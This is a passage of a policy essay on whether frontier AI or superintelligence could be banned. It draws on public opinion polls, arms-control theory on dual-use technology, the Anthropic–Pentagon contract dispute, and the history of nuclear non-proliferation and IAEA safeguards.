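Support for prohibition is higher when pollsters ask about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. In it, 64% said either that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is shown to be safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that about 30% of Americans chose "never". For "expert-level" AI, a less advanced kind, 17% chose "never" and another 40% wanted a halt until it was safe.

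ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) describes a YouGov poll in which 60% of respondents in Britain supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans and 73% supported halting the quick development of superintelligence. The gap is probably due in part to the word "quick", since people can oppose haste without wanting a prohibition.

The sponsors of both surveys campaign for the policies they asked about. The Future of Life Institute also gave participants short descriptions of the technology first, and few people had thought much about superintelligence before being polled. Their answers might change if companies spent a year advertising the cures and cheap services that a ban would delay. Still, Pew, which doesn't campaign for these policies, also found a large majority uneasy about the pace of AI.

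Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers public support for limits plausible in the United States and Britain but describes the data elsewhere as sparse. A worldwide treaty would also need China, and American and British polls don't show what the Chinese public would accept.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known public demand for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. Its signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is both agreement among most scientists that it can be done safely and under control, and "strong public buy-in". The statement does not specify who would decide when either condition had been met.

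More than 50,000 people had signed by November 2025, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, according to the Center for AI Safety. By July 2026 the total was 71,390, including 5,000 signatures from a petition by another organisation, Ekō. Transformer lists Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the Pope's AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and the former US national security officials Mike Mullen and Susan Rice. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Daron Acemoglu also signed, according to the Future of Life Institute. Acemoglu estimates that AI's economic value is low, so he has little reason to think that banning its most advanced form would sacrifice much.

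Seventy thousand signatures is a small number for a worldwide petition, and people who sign petitions are not typical of the public. The list of signatories is better evidence that the demand has support on both left and right. A politician who backed a ban on superintelligence would have allies on both sides, which is unusual in American politics.

### Using AI while wanting less of it

Americans have become more hostile to AI while using it more. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of Americans had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier, and only 27% said they had never used it. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% in the same poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than the year before. Young people use AI a great deal, yet Pew Research Center's *Americans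 and AI 2026* (2026) found that their views lean negative too. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

Many people who use AI must also worry about it. If roughly 73% of adults have used AI and 64% think it is developing too quickly, then at least 37% fall into both groups. This is only a rough minimum because the figures come from different polls. In Britain, a 2025/26 survey by DSIT, the government's technology department, found that 56% of adults used AI that produces text or speech. Some of them are probably also among the 60% who would prohibit AI smarter than humans.

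Someone can, without contradiction, use a chatbot to write a cover letter and hope that no company builds a machine better than humans at everything. The Statement on Superintelligence makes the same distinction, saying that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity" before it turns to superintelligence. Others may use AI reluctantly, because their employer expects it or because a search engine puts an AI answer at the top of the page.

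Keeping today's tools while banning superintelligence might be harder in practice. Investors partly fund free chatbot services, and some do so in the hope of far more powerful systems. If a treaty ended that hope, companies might charge more or offer less. None of these poll questions covered whether people would accept that, or whether they would give up the AI they already use, as an outright ban would require. So there is no good measure of how strongly the public would resist such a ban.

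### Votes against data centres

Americans have been more willing to ban the data centres that AI runs in. On 3 November 2026, communities in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, and voters chose restrictions or bans in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Piqua, Urbana and three other Ohio communities banned data centres altogether, and four more banned any that use over 25 megawatts. In a poll the month before, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

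These votes are poor evidence that people want to ban AI. Voters mostly worried about electricity, water, land and noise, and might have objected just as much to a warehouse that used as much power. The votes also took place in communities where the issue was already contentious, and some were only advisory. They do fit Olson's logic, with the sides reversed. A data centre's noise and demands on the grid are concentrated in one town while its benefits spread across the world, so its neighbours have a good reason to organise.

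A town's refusal of a data centre does not reduce the amount of AI in the world if the developer builds it somewhere else, but enough refusals would make computing power scarcer and more expensive. They could also change national politics. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio that day, had made data centres a central part of his campaign.

### What governments want from AI

Governments have their own reasons to resist a ban. AI investment now helps drive US economic growth, which brings in tax revenue. Governments also fear falling behind. Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Under a treaty, the US could lose that lead if China cheated, and China might suspect that the treaty would keep it permanently behind.

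The American and British governments have both been more permissive on AI than their publics. Only 31% of Americans approved of Trump's handling of AI in September 2026, and *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI* (Perrigo, 2025) reported that the British public wanted far stricter rules than its government did. This may be politically possible partly because voters see no better party to support. In the American poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI and 21% trusted Republicans more, while 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job.

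The fear of falling behind is an objection to stopping alone. A treaty that also bound China would partly address it if each side could check that the other was complying, but a government that wants AI mainly for growth would still have reason to object.

### Could resistance to a ban grow?

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments that delay may find AI much harder to restrain. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict international limits on AI. Most of his paper concerns technical obstacles, such as chips spreading to places where governments cannot find them. He also describes five political obstacles. Three are mainly between states, such as a refusal to accept inspection, and the other two concern the people and companies that benefit from AI.

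Barnett argues that as the economy, the armed forces and ordinary people come to depend on AI, the immediate drawbacks of restraint will grow and become more visible than the risks of AI. Investors will have paid for data centres expecting AI to keep improving. People may become attached to AI companions or credit AI with medical breakthroughs, and companies can promise such benefits before they arrive. Barnett rates this dependence as difficult to reverse.

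The other is the influence of AI companies, which Barnett expects to grow richer and more powerful. He says their leaders got their jobs partly because they believe in advanced AI, and that they would gain enormously from it. The companies could also use their own systems to persuade the public, and he cites one case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. He considers company influence reversible, presumably because governments can still regulate companies that have become powerful. But a treaty would not end that influence. Finke expects businesses with a stake in frontier AI to work hard to meet whatever condition would lift a limit, whether or not lifting it was safe.

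So far, the evidence from 2026 does not support Barnett's prediction about the public. If dependence made people more protective of AI, their opinion of it should have improved as they used it more, but in the United States it got worse. Barnett acknowledges that job losses and misuse could turn people against AI. The super PACs' poor results also suggest that money buys less influence over AI policy than he fears, at least once voters are paying attention.

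But dependence may not show up in opinion polls until someone threatens to take AI away. People complain about their phone companies without giving up their phones. Firms that have replaced staff or older software with AI would find it expensive to go back, and there will be more of these firms each year. Barnett's view would be weakened if voters kept supporting limits after politicians told them the cost, or if businesses adapted to a costly government rule without much protest.

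Dependence on today's AI is a strong reason to expect resistance to an outright ban, but a much weaker reason to expect resistance to a limit on future systems. Barnett's own proposal caps the computing power used to train new models and lets people keep running existing ones, partly to make the proposal more politically acceptable.

Companies' resistance to regulation and the US government's resistance to slowing down are both well documented, although several heads of AI companies now say they would slow down if their competitors did. There is much less evidence that the public would resist a ban. People might well fight to keep the AI they use, but polls suggest they would support a ban on superintelligence, so a government that refused to impose one could not easily cite public opposition as its reason.

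## Can military AI be told apart from civilian AI?

If inspectors could tell military AI from civilian AI, governments could ban the military kind without restricting the companies and users who would otherwise resist a ban. The leading theory of how dual use affects arms control suggests that inspectors cannot tell them apart, and that AI is among the technologies states find hardest to limit. But the evidence for the theory comes from weapons such as missiles and warships, and the theory fits some kinds of AI much better than others.

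### What inspectors need to see and states need to hide

A state that agrees to limit its weapons wants to know whether the other side is cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections can also make the inspected state easier to attack. An inspector who looks for banned missiles at a military base also learns how the base is laid out and what else the army keeps there. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep to the deal.

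Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. Leaving out a discount for later benefits, cheating in secret does not pay if

(p + d(1 − p)) × R ≥ pG − c

Here p is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the other state detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. R is the most the deal can offer for complying, G is the gain from having the weapon, and c is the cost of the programme. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, since the other state finds out either by detecting the programme or by seeing the finished weapon. The right side is the cheater's expected gain.

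Suppose p is 10%, R is 20, G is 100 and c is 2. The expected gain from cheating is 8, so the deal holds if the other state detects at least a third of unfinished programmes in each period. If that state's spies and satellites can find half of them, it needs no inspectors. If they find only a fifth, because the programme looks like an ordinary civilian industry, inspectors have to find enough of the rest to reach a third. If inspections that thorough would leave the inspected state open to attack, no deal is possible.

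Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed only cheating, some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. A state with nothing else to hide could let inspectors see everything. Dual use matters in this model because it makes cheating harder to spot from outside, so states have to rely on inspections they may not be able to tolerate.

The great powers faced this problem between the world wars, when they limited battleships but not aircraft. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, where spies and journalists could follow its progress. A factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so a limit on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain did not want inspectors, partly because its forces were weaker than other countries realised. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that they would reveal "the bareness of the cupboard".

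### Two ways of being dual use

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so labeling a technology dual use does little to show whether states can limit it. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) replace the label with two measures, distinguishability and integration.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military form of a technology from the civilian form. They judge it by four attributes:

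- Physical properties. A warship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks.
- Development path. Some weapons need their own equipment and production methods, while others come out of the same plants as civilian goods.
- Deployment. Armed forces may keep or operate a technology in places and ways that civilians do not.
- Speed of conversion. The longer it takes to turn the civilian version into a weapon, the more time other states have to notice.

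After the First World War, the victorious Allies asked their inspectors to separate Germany's general-use machinery from its machinery for making arms, but many machines could do both. Vaynman and Volpe cite a firm that made artillery while claiming to do railway work. The inspectors had to make repeated, unannounced visits, which Germany could not refuse because it had lost the war.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Its two attributes come from the economics of general-purpose technologies: pervasiveness, the range of tasks the technology does, and marginal cost, what it costs to make or use one more unit. High integration makes inspections more dangerous because inspectors see more that is unrelated to the treaty. For example, a visit to a shipyard may reveal a good deal about a country's navy and its commercial shipbuilders, whereas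 a visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about its tanks.

Vaynman and Volpe applied the two measures to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Several technologies changed over time, which gave 29 cases in all.

| | Niche (low integration) | Widely used (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Best prospects, since states can check from outside and inspections reveal little. 2 cases, including long-range rockets after 1970 | Modest prospects, since inspections reveal too much but states can often do without them. 16 cases, including warships and artillery |
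| Hard to distinguish | Modest prospects, since states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. 6 cases, including nuclear technology | Worst prospects, since states need intrusive inspections and cannot tolerate them. 5 cases, including cyber weapons |

They call the bottom right-hand cell the "dead zone". Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating there would expose too many other secrets, and lighter inspections would miss too much. The cell contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones (since 2006), space technology (since 1970) and biotechnology (since 1953).

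The results mostly fit the predictions. Vaynman and Volpe treat five cases, including airships and hypersonic vehicles, as neutral because other factors make the effect of technology hard to isolate. In the dead zone, only biotechnology produced a new arms control treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, and they count this in the theory's favour because states had no good way to verify it. That interpretation is generous to the theory, because the study is evidence that states struggle to make *verifiable* agreements in the dead zone, but much weaker evidence that they cannot make agreements there at all.

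The researchers also did the scoring themselves, with only two or three grades and plenty of room for judgement. They considered technology with all other factors held equal, which never happens in practice. In her later book, Vaynman gives more weight to domestic politics and argues that leadership changes or unrest can make a deal possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

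### How long-range rockets became distinguishable

In January 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing numbers. Freezing missiles was difficult because the rockets that carried nuclear warheads were much the same as those that carried satellites. American intelligence had reported in 1962 that the Soviet space programme and military shared boosters and launch sites. A country could build extra boosters for space exploration, store them and fit warheads to them later.

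The American plan allowed unlimited production of space rockets, but each side would have to declare its factories, announce its production plans and launches, explain what every booster was for, and let observers look at each rocket before it flew. The talks failed. The Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors, and American officials worried that inspecting the part of a missile that carries the warhead might reveal how American warheads worked.

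By about 1970 space rockets and missiles had become different in design and operation. Space rockets became larger, and crews fuelled them with liquid propellant on open launch pads at well-known sites, after days of preparation. Missiles had to survive an attack and launch at short notice, so the superpowers moved them into hardened silos and later onto mobile launchers. In 1971 American intelligence could easily tell Soviet missiles from Soviet space rockets. When the superpowers negotiated limits on long-range missiles in the 1970s (SALT I and SALT II), the United States stopped asking for inspections, and both negotiations ended in agreements.

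Coe and Vaynman had instead credited the same success to spy satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without entering the country. Vaynman and Volpe reply that satellites had already found the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, and that the 1971 intelligence estimate attributed the improvement to changes in the rockets. Vaynman worked on both studies. The two explanations are hard to separate because a silo helps a foreign observer only if the observer can photograph it.

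The disagreement matters for AI. If better satellites were enough, better monitoring might one day make AI easier to limit, even if AI itself stayed the same. If the rockets had to change, armed forces might have to build or deploy their AI differently from everyone else's. Such a change could happen for unrelated reasons, since no one moved missiles into silos to make arms control easier. It could also reverse, as China and Iran have both launched space rockets from mobile launchers, and in 2022 Iran tested a satellite rocket that used solid fuel, as many missiles do.

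### Why talks on anti-satellite weapons failed

Satellites changed in the opposite direction. In the 1960s only governments had them, and each did a narrow job. Analysts could usually work out what a Soviet satellite was for from its orbit and radio signals. In 1967 the superpowers signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit but does not provide for inspections. American officials expected their own intelligence agencies to spot any deployment large enough to matter.

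From the 1970s, space technology became more widely used, and its military uses became harder to tell apart from its civilian ones. Spacecraft became better at manoeuvring and docking, which could be used to repair a satellite or to destroy one. Satellites were also becoming essential to ordinary military operations, such as navigation and targeting, and in the 1980s to businesses such as shipping.

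The Carter administration tried to negotiate a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the Space Shuttle. The Americans refused because they regarded the shuttle as civilian, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to check that the shuttle would never attack a satellite. The Americans, in turn, worried that Soviet satellites might carry hidden weapons.

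The Reagan administration rejected new Soviet proposals in the early 1980s, telling Congress in 1984 that no one could verify a complete ban because many spacecraft built for other purposes could attack satellites. Inspections might have helped, but they would have risked exposing secret American systems and could have interfered with civilian uses of space. Further talks from 1987 to 1989 failed over the same problem. Vaynman and Volpe count these as three failed negotiations, although their appendix describes the second as Soviet proposals that Washington turned down.

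The case is persuasive because the same two governments were agreeing to inspections elsewhere. In 1987 they signed a treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range land-based missiles and allowed intrusive inspections, and in 1991 they signed another that limited long-range missiles. Hostility between them therefore cannot by itself explain why they failed only in space.

But the attempt to ban space weapons may have failed for other reasons. From 1983 the Reagan administration was working on missile defences that would have put weapons in space, so it had a military motive for refusing a ban. Governments that do not want a treaty often conclude that it cannot be verified. The 1984 report is good evidence that the verification problem existed, but not that solving it would have changed Reagan's mind.

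### Commercial drones in the war in Ukraine

Drones were once easy to classify, since almost every capable drone belonged to an army or an intelligence agency. Vaynman and Volpe date the change to 2006, when the US Federal Aviation Administration issued its first commercial drone licence. Competition then made small drones cheap and reliable, and farmers, builders and film crews bought them. States had agreed in 1987 to control exports of drones above a certain range and payload, but by 2012 those controls covered only 7% of the drone systems on the market.

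After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies flew camera drones made by the Chinese company DJI, the largest manufacturer of consumer drones. Soldiers used them to find targets and, with a simple release mechanism, to drop grenades. DJI suspended its business in both countries in April 2022, but soldiers and volunteers kept buying its drones elsewhere. *The Tragedy of Productivity* cites this war as an example of how quickly competition can overtake efforts at control, since both sides rapidly expanded their production and use of drones while diplomats were still discussing rules for such weapons.

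A ban on military drones would have been very hard to check when soldiers and wedding photographers could use the same drones, because inspectors could not have told them apart until someone attached a grenade. A drone carrying a grenade is plainly a weapon, so inspectors enforcing a rule about armed drones would at least have known what to look for. AI software has no comparable visible feature that marks it as a weapon.

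### Does AI belong in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe end their study by applying the theory to AI. They expect military AI to look the same as civilian AI from outside, because any sign of a system's purpose will lie deep in its code. An inspector would need to examine the system's inner workings to tell which kind it is. But AI will also be built into many weapons and products, so states will fear that even a limited inspection could reveal secrets about the rest. They conclude that the challenges to controlling military AI will be "insurmountable".

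The four attributes mostly support this for a large language model like those behind chatbots. The model is a file of numbers, so a satellite cannot photograph it. Developers train it in much the same way for any customer. An observer can learn a little more from deployment, since armies run some models on classified networks, but foreign inspectors are unlikely to gain access to those. Conversion may take no time, because a model that summarises insurance claims can summarise intelligence reports unchanged. Integration is also high, since copies cost almost nothing and both offices and armed forces already use chatbots widely.

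AI trained for a narrow job may be easier to identify as military or civilian. A model that predicts engine failures in a fighter jet is trained on records that no civilian factory has, and one that recognises tanks in aerial photographs has few civilian uses. An inspector who could see the training data could probably tell what each model was for. But few armies would show a rival their maintenance records or reconnaissance photographs, so disclosure would remain a problem even where detection was easier.

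The bigger weakness in the argument is that its evidence doesn't cover AI. Vaynman and Volpe included only complete weapons and the platforms that carry them. They left out components such as semiconductors, enabling technologies such as electricity, and means of production such as high-performance computers. AI is mostly an enabling technology, as they say themselves, so their conclusion about it applies a theory of weapons to something their data set would have excluded.

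Vaynman and Volpe roughly score some of the technologies they left out. They rate semiconductors, electricity, railways and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely used, and states have never made arms control agreements to limit any of them. Vaynman and Volpe don't count this as further evidence for the dead zone. Countries had little to gain from restraining each other's use of electricity, for example, so the lack of a treaty does not show that verification was the obstacle.

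Some of the military AI that is hardest to tell apart from civilian AI may also be AI that few governments would try to ban. Predictive maintenance and chatbots that fill in forms are among the military uses that most resemble civilian AI, and governments have little reason to want a treaty against them. Governments have more reason to fear weapons that choose their own targets, or systems that no one can control.

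### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's contract dispute with the US Department of War showed how little one can learn about a model's use from the model itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the court's opinion, Anthropic had loosened its other terms for national security customers but kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

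In January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording. The company refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

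Anthropic challenged the decision, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the department had ample support for treating Claude as a security risk under a 2018 procurement law. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August.

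The dispute was about how the armed forces could use Claude, which they already had and which Anthropic wanted to keep selling to them. Anthropic makes versions of Claude for national security customers that are more willing to handle classified material, but the same model could help an analyst summarise foreign news or search records of American citizens. An inspector who examined a copy of the model would learn very little about which of these the analyst was doing.

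Anthropic also tried to draw a line between different military and government uses. Vaynman and Volpe define distinguishability in terms of telling military uses from civilian ones, which would not have been enough here. An inspector who knew that a model belonged to the army would still have to find out whether the army was using it to plan supply convoys or to choose targets.

The case also shows how little a user may be able to tell about a model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. If the Pentagon could not rule out hidden influence in software it was running itself, a foreign inspector with a few days' access would be much less likely to work out what the software was for.

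A treaty could, however, rely on evidence outside the model. Mass surveillance requires data about millions of people, and an autonomous weapon requires a weapon for the model to control. Vaynman and Volpe similarly suggest restricting what states do with any technology in the dead zone, instead of whether they have it. They acknowledge that other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. That may be acceptable for a rule about surveillance, but it is a poor way to deal with a system that could cause a catastrophe the first time someone used it.

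### What a data centre gives away

AI hardware is easier to see than AI software. A data centre built to train a leading model is a large industrial site that can use as much electricity as a small city, and a government would struggle to hide its construction from satellites. This might suggest that the hardware, unlike the software, lies outside the dead zone.

Military and civilian users rely on the same chips, which is why Vaynman and Volpe score semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish. A data centre training a model for an army looks, from above, like one training a model for an advertising company. Satellite images can show the site's approximate size and power use, but not whom it serves.

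Some treaties may only need to regulate the size of a training run. If states agreed to limit how much compute anyone could use to train a model, they would not need to know whether the developer was military or civilian. Coe and Vaynman describe an arrangement of this kind in a footnote about the 1930s. The great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military, and spies could then have reported any vehicle factory as a violation. But no government would have agreed to give up cars and lorries.

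Dual use makes a ban on military AI alone the hardest kind to verify. A limit that also covers civilian AI is easier to verify but more expensive. Narrower restrictions may therefore be easier for governments to accept but harder to verify, which complicates the argument against an outright ban, because that argument assumes narrower restrictions are more practical.

Coe and Vaynman compare two ways of stopping a country from building nuclear weapons. Inspectors can watch the plants that produce nuclear material, which are few and large and work slowly, or they can look for the work of turning that material into a bomb, which is quick and could take place at many military bases. Watching the plants is easier and reveals fewer military secrets. Training a leading AI model is like producing the nuclear material, because it takes an enormous site and often months of work. Adapting a finished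 model for military use is like building the bomb, because a small team can do it on ordinary equipment.

The comparison with nuclear plants is weaker on secrecy, because a nuclear plant does one job while a large data centre may serve thousands of customers. Inspectors who could see what the data centre's chips were doing might also see the business of banks, hospitals and government departments. Limits on training would therefore need some way of checking chips without reading everything that runs on them. A developer could also try to get around the limits by spreading its training over several smaller sites, or by relying more on extra compute when people use the model.

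How much civilians would lose depends on where states set the limit on training compute. If it were above what today's largest models used, nobody would have to give up a tool they already use. But a limit low enough to stop armies from training even small models would also stop most companies and universities from training them.

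## Why did nuclear energy stay legal when the bomb was restricted?

Nuclear energy stayed legal mainly because the countries that gave up nuclear weapons insisted on keeping it. After more than 20 years, diplomats settled on a peaceful-use bargain, in which states renounce a weapon and accept inspection but keep the right to the civilian technology. The first American plan was much stricter and would have barred countries from owning even a uranium mine.

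### The 1946 plan for international ownership

Early in 1946 the US government asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its leading scientist. They reported to a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official.

In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants unanimously rejected the obvious solution of outlawing the bomb, allowing peaceful uses and sending inspectors to check. Peaceful and military work shared the same mines and many of the same plants, so inspectors would have to follow the material through every stage. Inspecting a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through fine barriers, would take about 300 people. The inspectors would have to question staff of any rank and keep track of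 where scientists worked, and they would see industrial secrets. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

They also doubted that good scientists would take the job, which would mostly be auditing and looking for bad faith. Inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fall behind the people they were watching.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines, run the plants that made bomb material and do all research on nuclear explosives. Countries could still do other research and operate less dangerous power reactors under licence. This arrangement would make violations easier to detect. If any country could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to find out what each mine was for, but if only the authority could mine it, the existence of any other mine would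 be a warning sign, which the report called a "red light".

The consultants accepted a wider prohibition because it would be easier to check. Limits on AI training involve the same trade-off. But the consultants never proposed giving up nuclear power. The covering letter to their report, formally the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), praised the plan for leaving as much freedom as possible to national and private research.

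### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out controls. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and hand over its uranium while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm with no way to check that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb. In December, ten of the 12 members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and it was never adopted.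 The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI researchers have learned from this history, cites a study which concluded that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Stalin had already ordered a bomb, so he might have refused any plan that stopped him from finishing it. Commercial interests had little to do with the plan's failure, because no nuclear power industry existed yet, so the failure is poor evidence that useful technologies are hard to ban. It suggests instead that a country in the lead will struggle to persuade a rival that is behind to stop, which is a problem for any AI treaty between the United States and China.

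### Atoms for Peace

By December 1953 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had the bomb, and secrecy had failed to contain it. President Eisenhower proposed in his Atoms for Peace speech that governments give uranium to an international agency, which would use it for electricity, farming and medicine. The United States soon helped dozens of countries build research reactors in return for promises of peaceful use. American policy was now to spread national nuclear programmes, which the consultants of 1946 had called unsafe even under inspection.

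The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and stop its military use. The physicist Neuneck (2017) calls this mandate contradictory from the start. According to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors for Peace*, a review of a history of the agency, developing countries suspected that the great powers would use inspections to limit their access to nuclear technology. The IAEA did not hire its first inspector until two years after it opened, and did not carry out its first inspection until 1962.

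The Soviet Union began fully supporting inspections in 1963, which the IAEA attributes above all to Soviet worries about West Germany's growing nuclear programme. Power companies began ordering reactors in large numbers after Oyster Creek, an American plant that the IAEA calls the first to be truly cost-competitive. When serious treaty negotiations began, many governments had nuclear plans to protect.

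### What the non-proliferation treaty requires

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Almost every country has joined, though India, Pakistan and Israel never did. In the official text, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, four articles contain most of the bargain:

- Article II forbids countries without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them. It also covers "other nuclear explosive devices", so a country cannot build a bomb and call it a tool for digging canals.
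- Article III requires those countries to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspection by which the IAEA checks that they do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 are exempt.
- Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, so long as a country keeps to the bans on spreading and acquiring weapons. It also promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information.
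- Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline.

The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, describes this as two bargains. Countries without the bomb renounced it in return for help with nuclear energy and for the nuclear powers' promise to disarm.

Article II prohibits finished nuclear weapons. The treaty allows a country under safeguards to enrich uranium and to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, although these are the hardest steps in making a bomb.

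### Who wanted Article IV, and what West Germany feared

Countries with little nuclear industry wanted a promise that they could have one later. A U.S. State Department telegram records language Mexico proposed in 1967 that is very close to the treaty's final wording on the "inalienable right". Mexico also wanted countries with nuclear technology to have a "duty" to share it. The treaty softened this to a commitment to cooperate, which is much harder to enforce.

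West Germany already had a civilian nuclear industry, and its objections were more detailed. *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Hughes, 1967), a State Department intelligence assessment, listed them at the height of the dispute. Critics including the head of the Federation of German Industry feared that the treaty would hold back civilian research. Foreign Minister Willy Brandt, who supported the treaty in principle, warned against widening the technological gap between countries with the bomb and those without. Other critics expected IAEA inspectors from communist countries to steal industrial secrets. One member of parliament thought the Soviet Union could hinder West German companies by accusing civilian projects of being secret weapons work.

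British diplomats reported that the West Germans' fear of commercial espionage was shared in Brussels, Rome and other Western European capitals, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

The United States and Britain tried to meet these objections. President Johnson recommended that the treaty pledge "the full benefits of peaceful nuclear technology" to every country that signed, and American officials pointed out that a country could refuse any particular inspector. They also suggested that Euratom, the Western European nuclear agency, might carry out inspections for a time. West German engineers had promoted measuring nuclear material at certain "strategic points" so that inspectors would not need to roam the whole plant, and this idea went into the treaty's preamble.

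West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969, after Brandt became chancellor. It delayed ratification until Euratom and the IAEA agreed in 1973 on how to share inspections (Tsuzaki 2014, *West Germany's Diplomatic Actions*). It ratified the treaty in 1975 (Wilson Center, *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*).

Industry did not have to force governments to keep civilian nuclear power legal, because no major government was proposing to ban it. West Germany had commercial complaints about the treaty, but Hughes thought it objected more to being left permanently inferior to Britain and France, and to Washington and Moscow having made a deal behind its back. British negotiators spent far more effort on NATO's nuclear arrangements and on safeguards than on Article IV.

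Industry still shaped the treaty, mostly by limiting what inspectors could do. Its complaints were easier to satisfy than West Germany's wish for equal status, which no wording about reactors could provide. Governments negotiating over AI may likewise talk about their companies when they are really worried about their status, and commercial assurances alone will not persuade those governments.

### How safeguards work

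Safeguards resemble a financial audit. The operator of a nuclear plant keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors check them by measuring samples. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. For each period they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of material, receives 200 kg and ships 190 kg. It should have 510 kg left. If inspectors measure 507 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for, and they have to judge whether the cause is measurement error, material stuck in the pipes or theft.

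The IAEA judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which a country could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the type of uranium atom that sustains a chain reaction, and uranium is highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235. The agency also aims to detect a diversion before the country could turn the material into a weapon. Its goal is to do this within about a month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and within about a year for ordinary reactor fuel.

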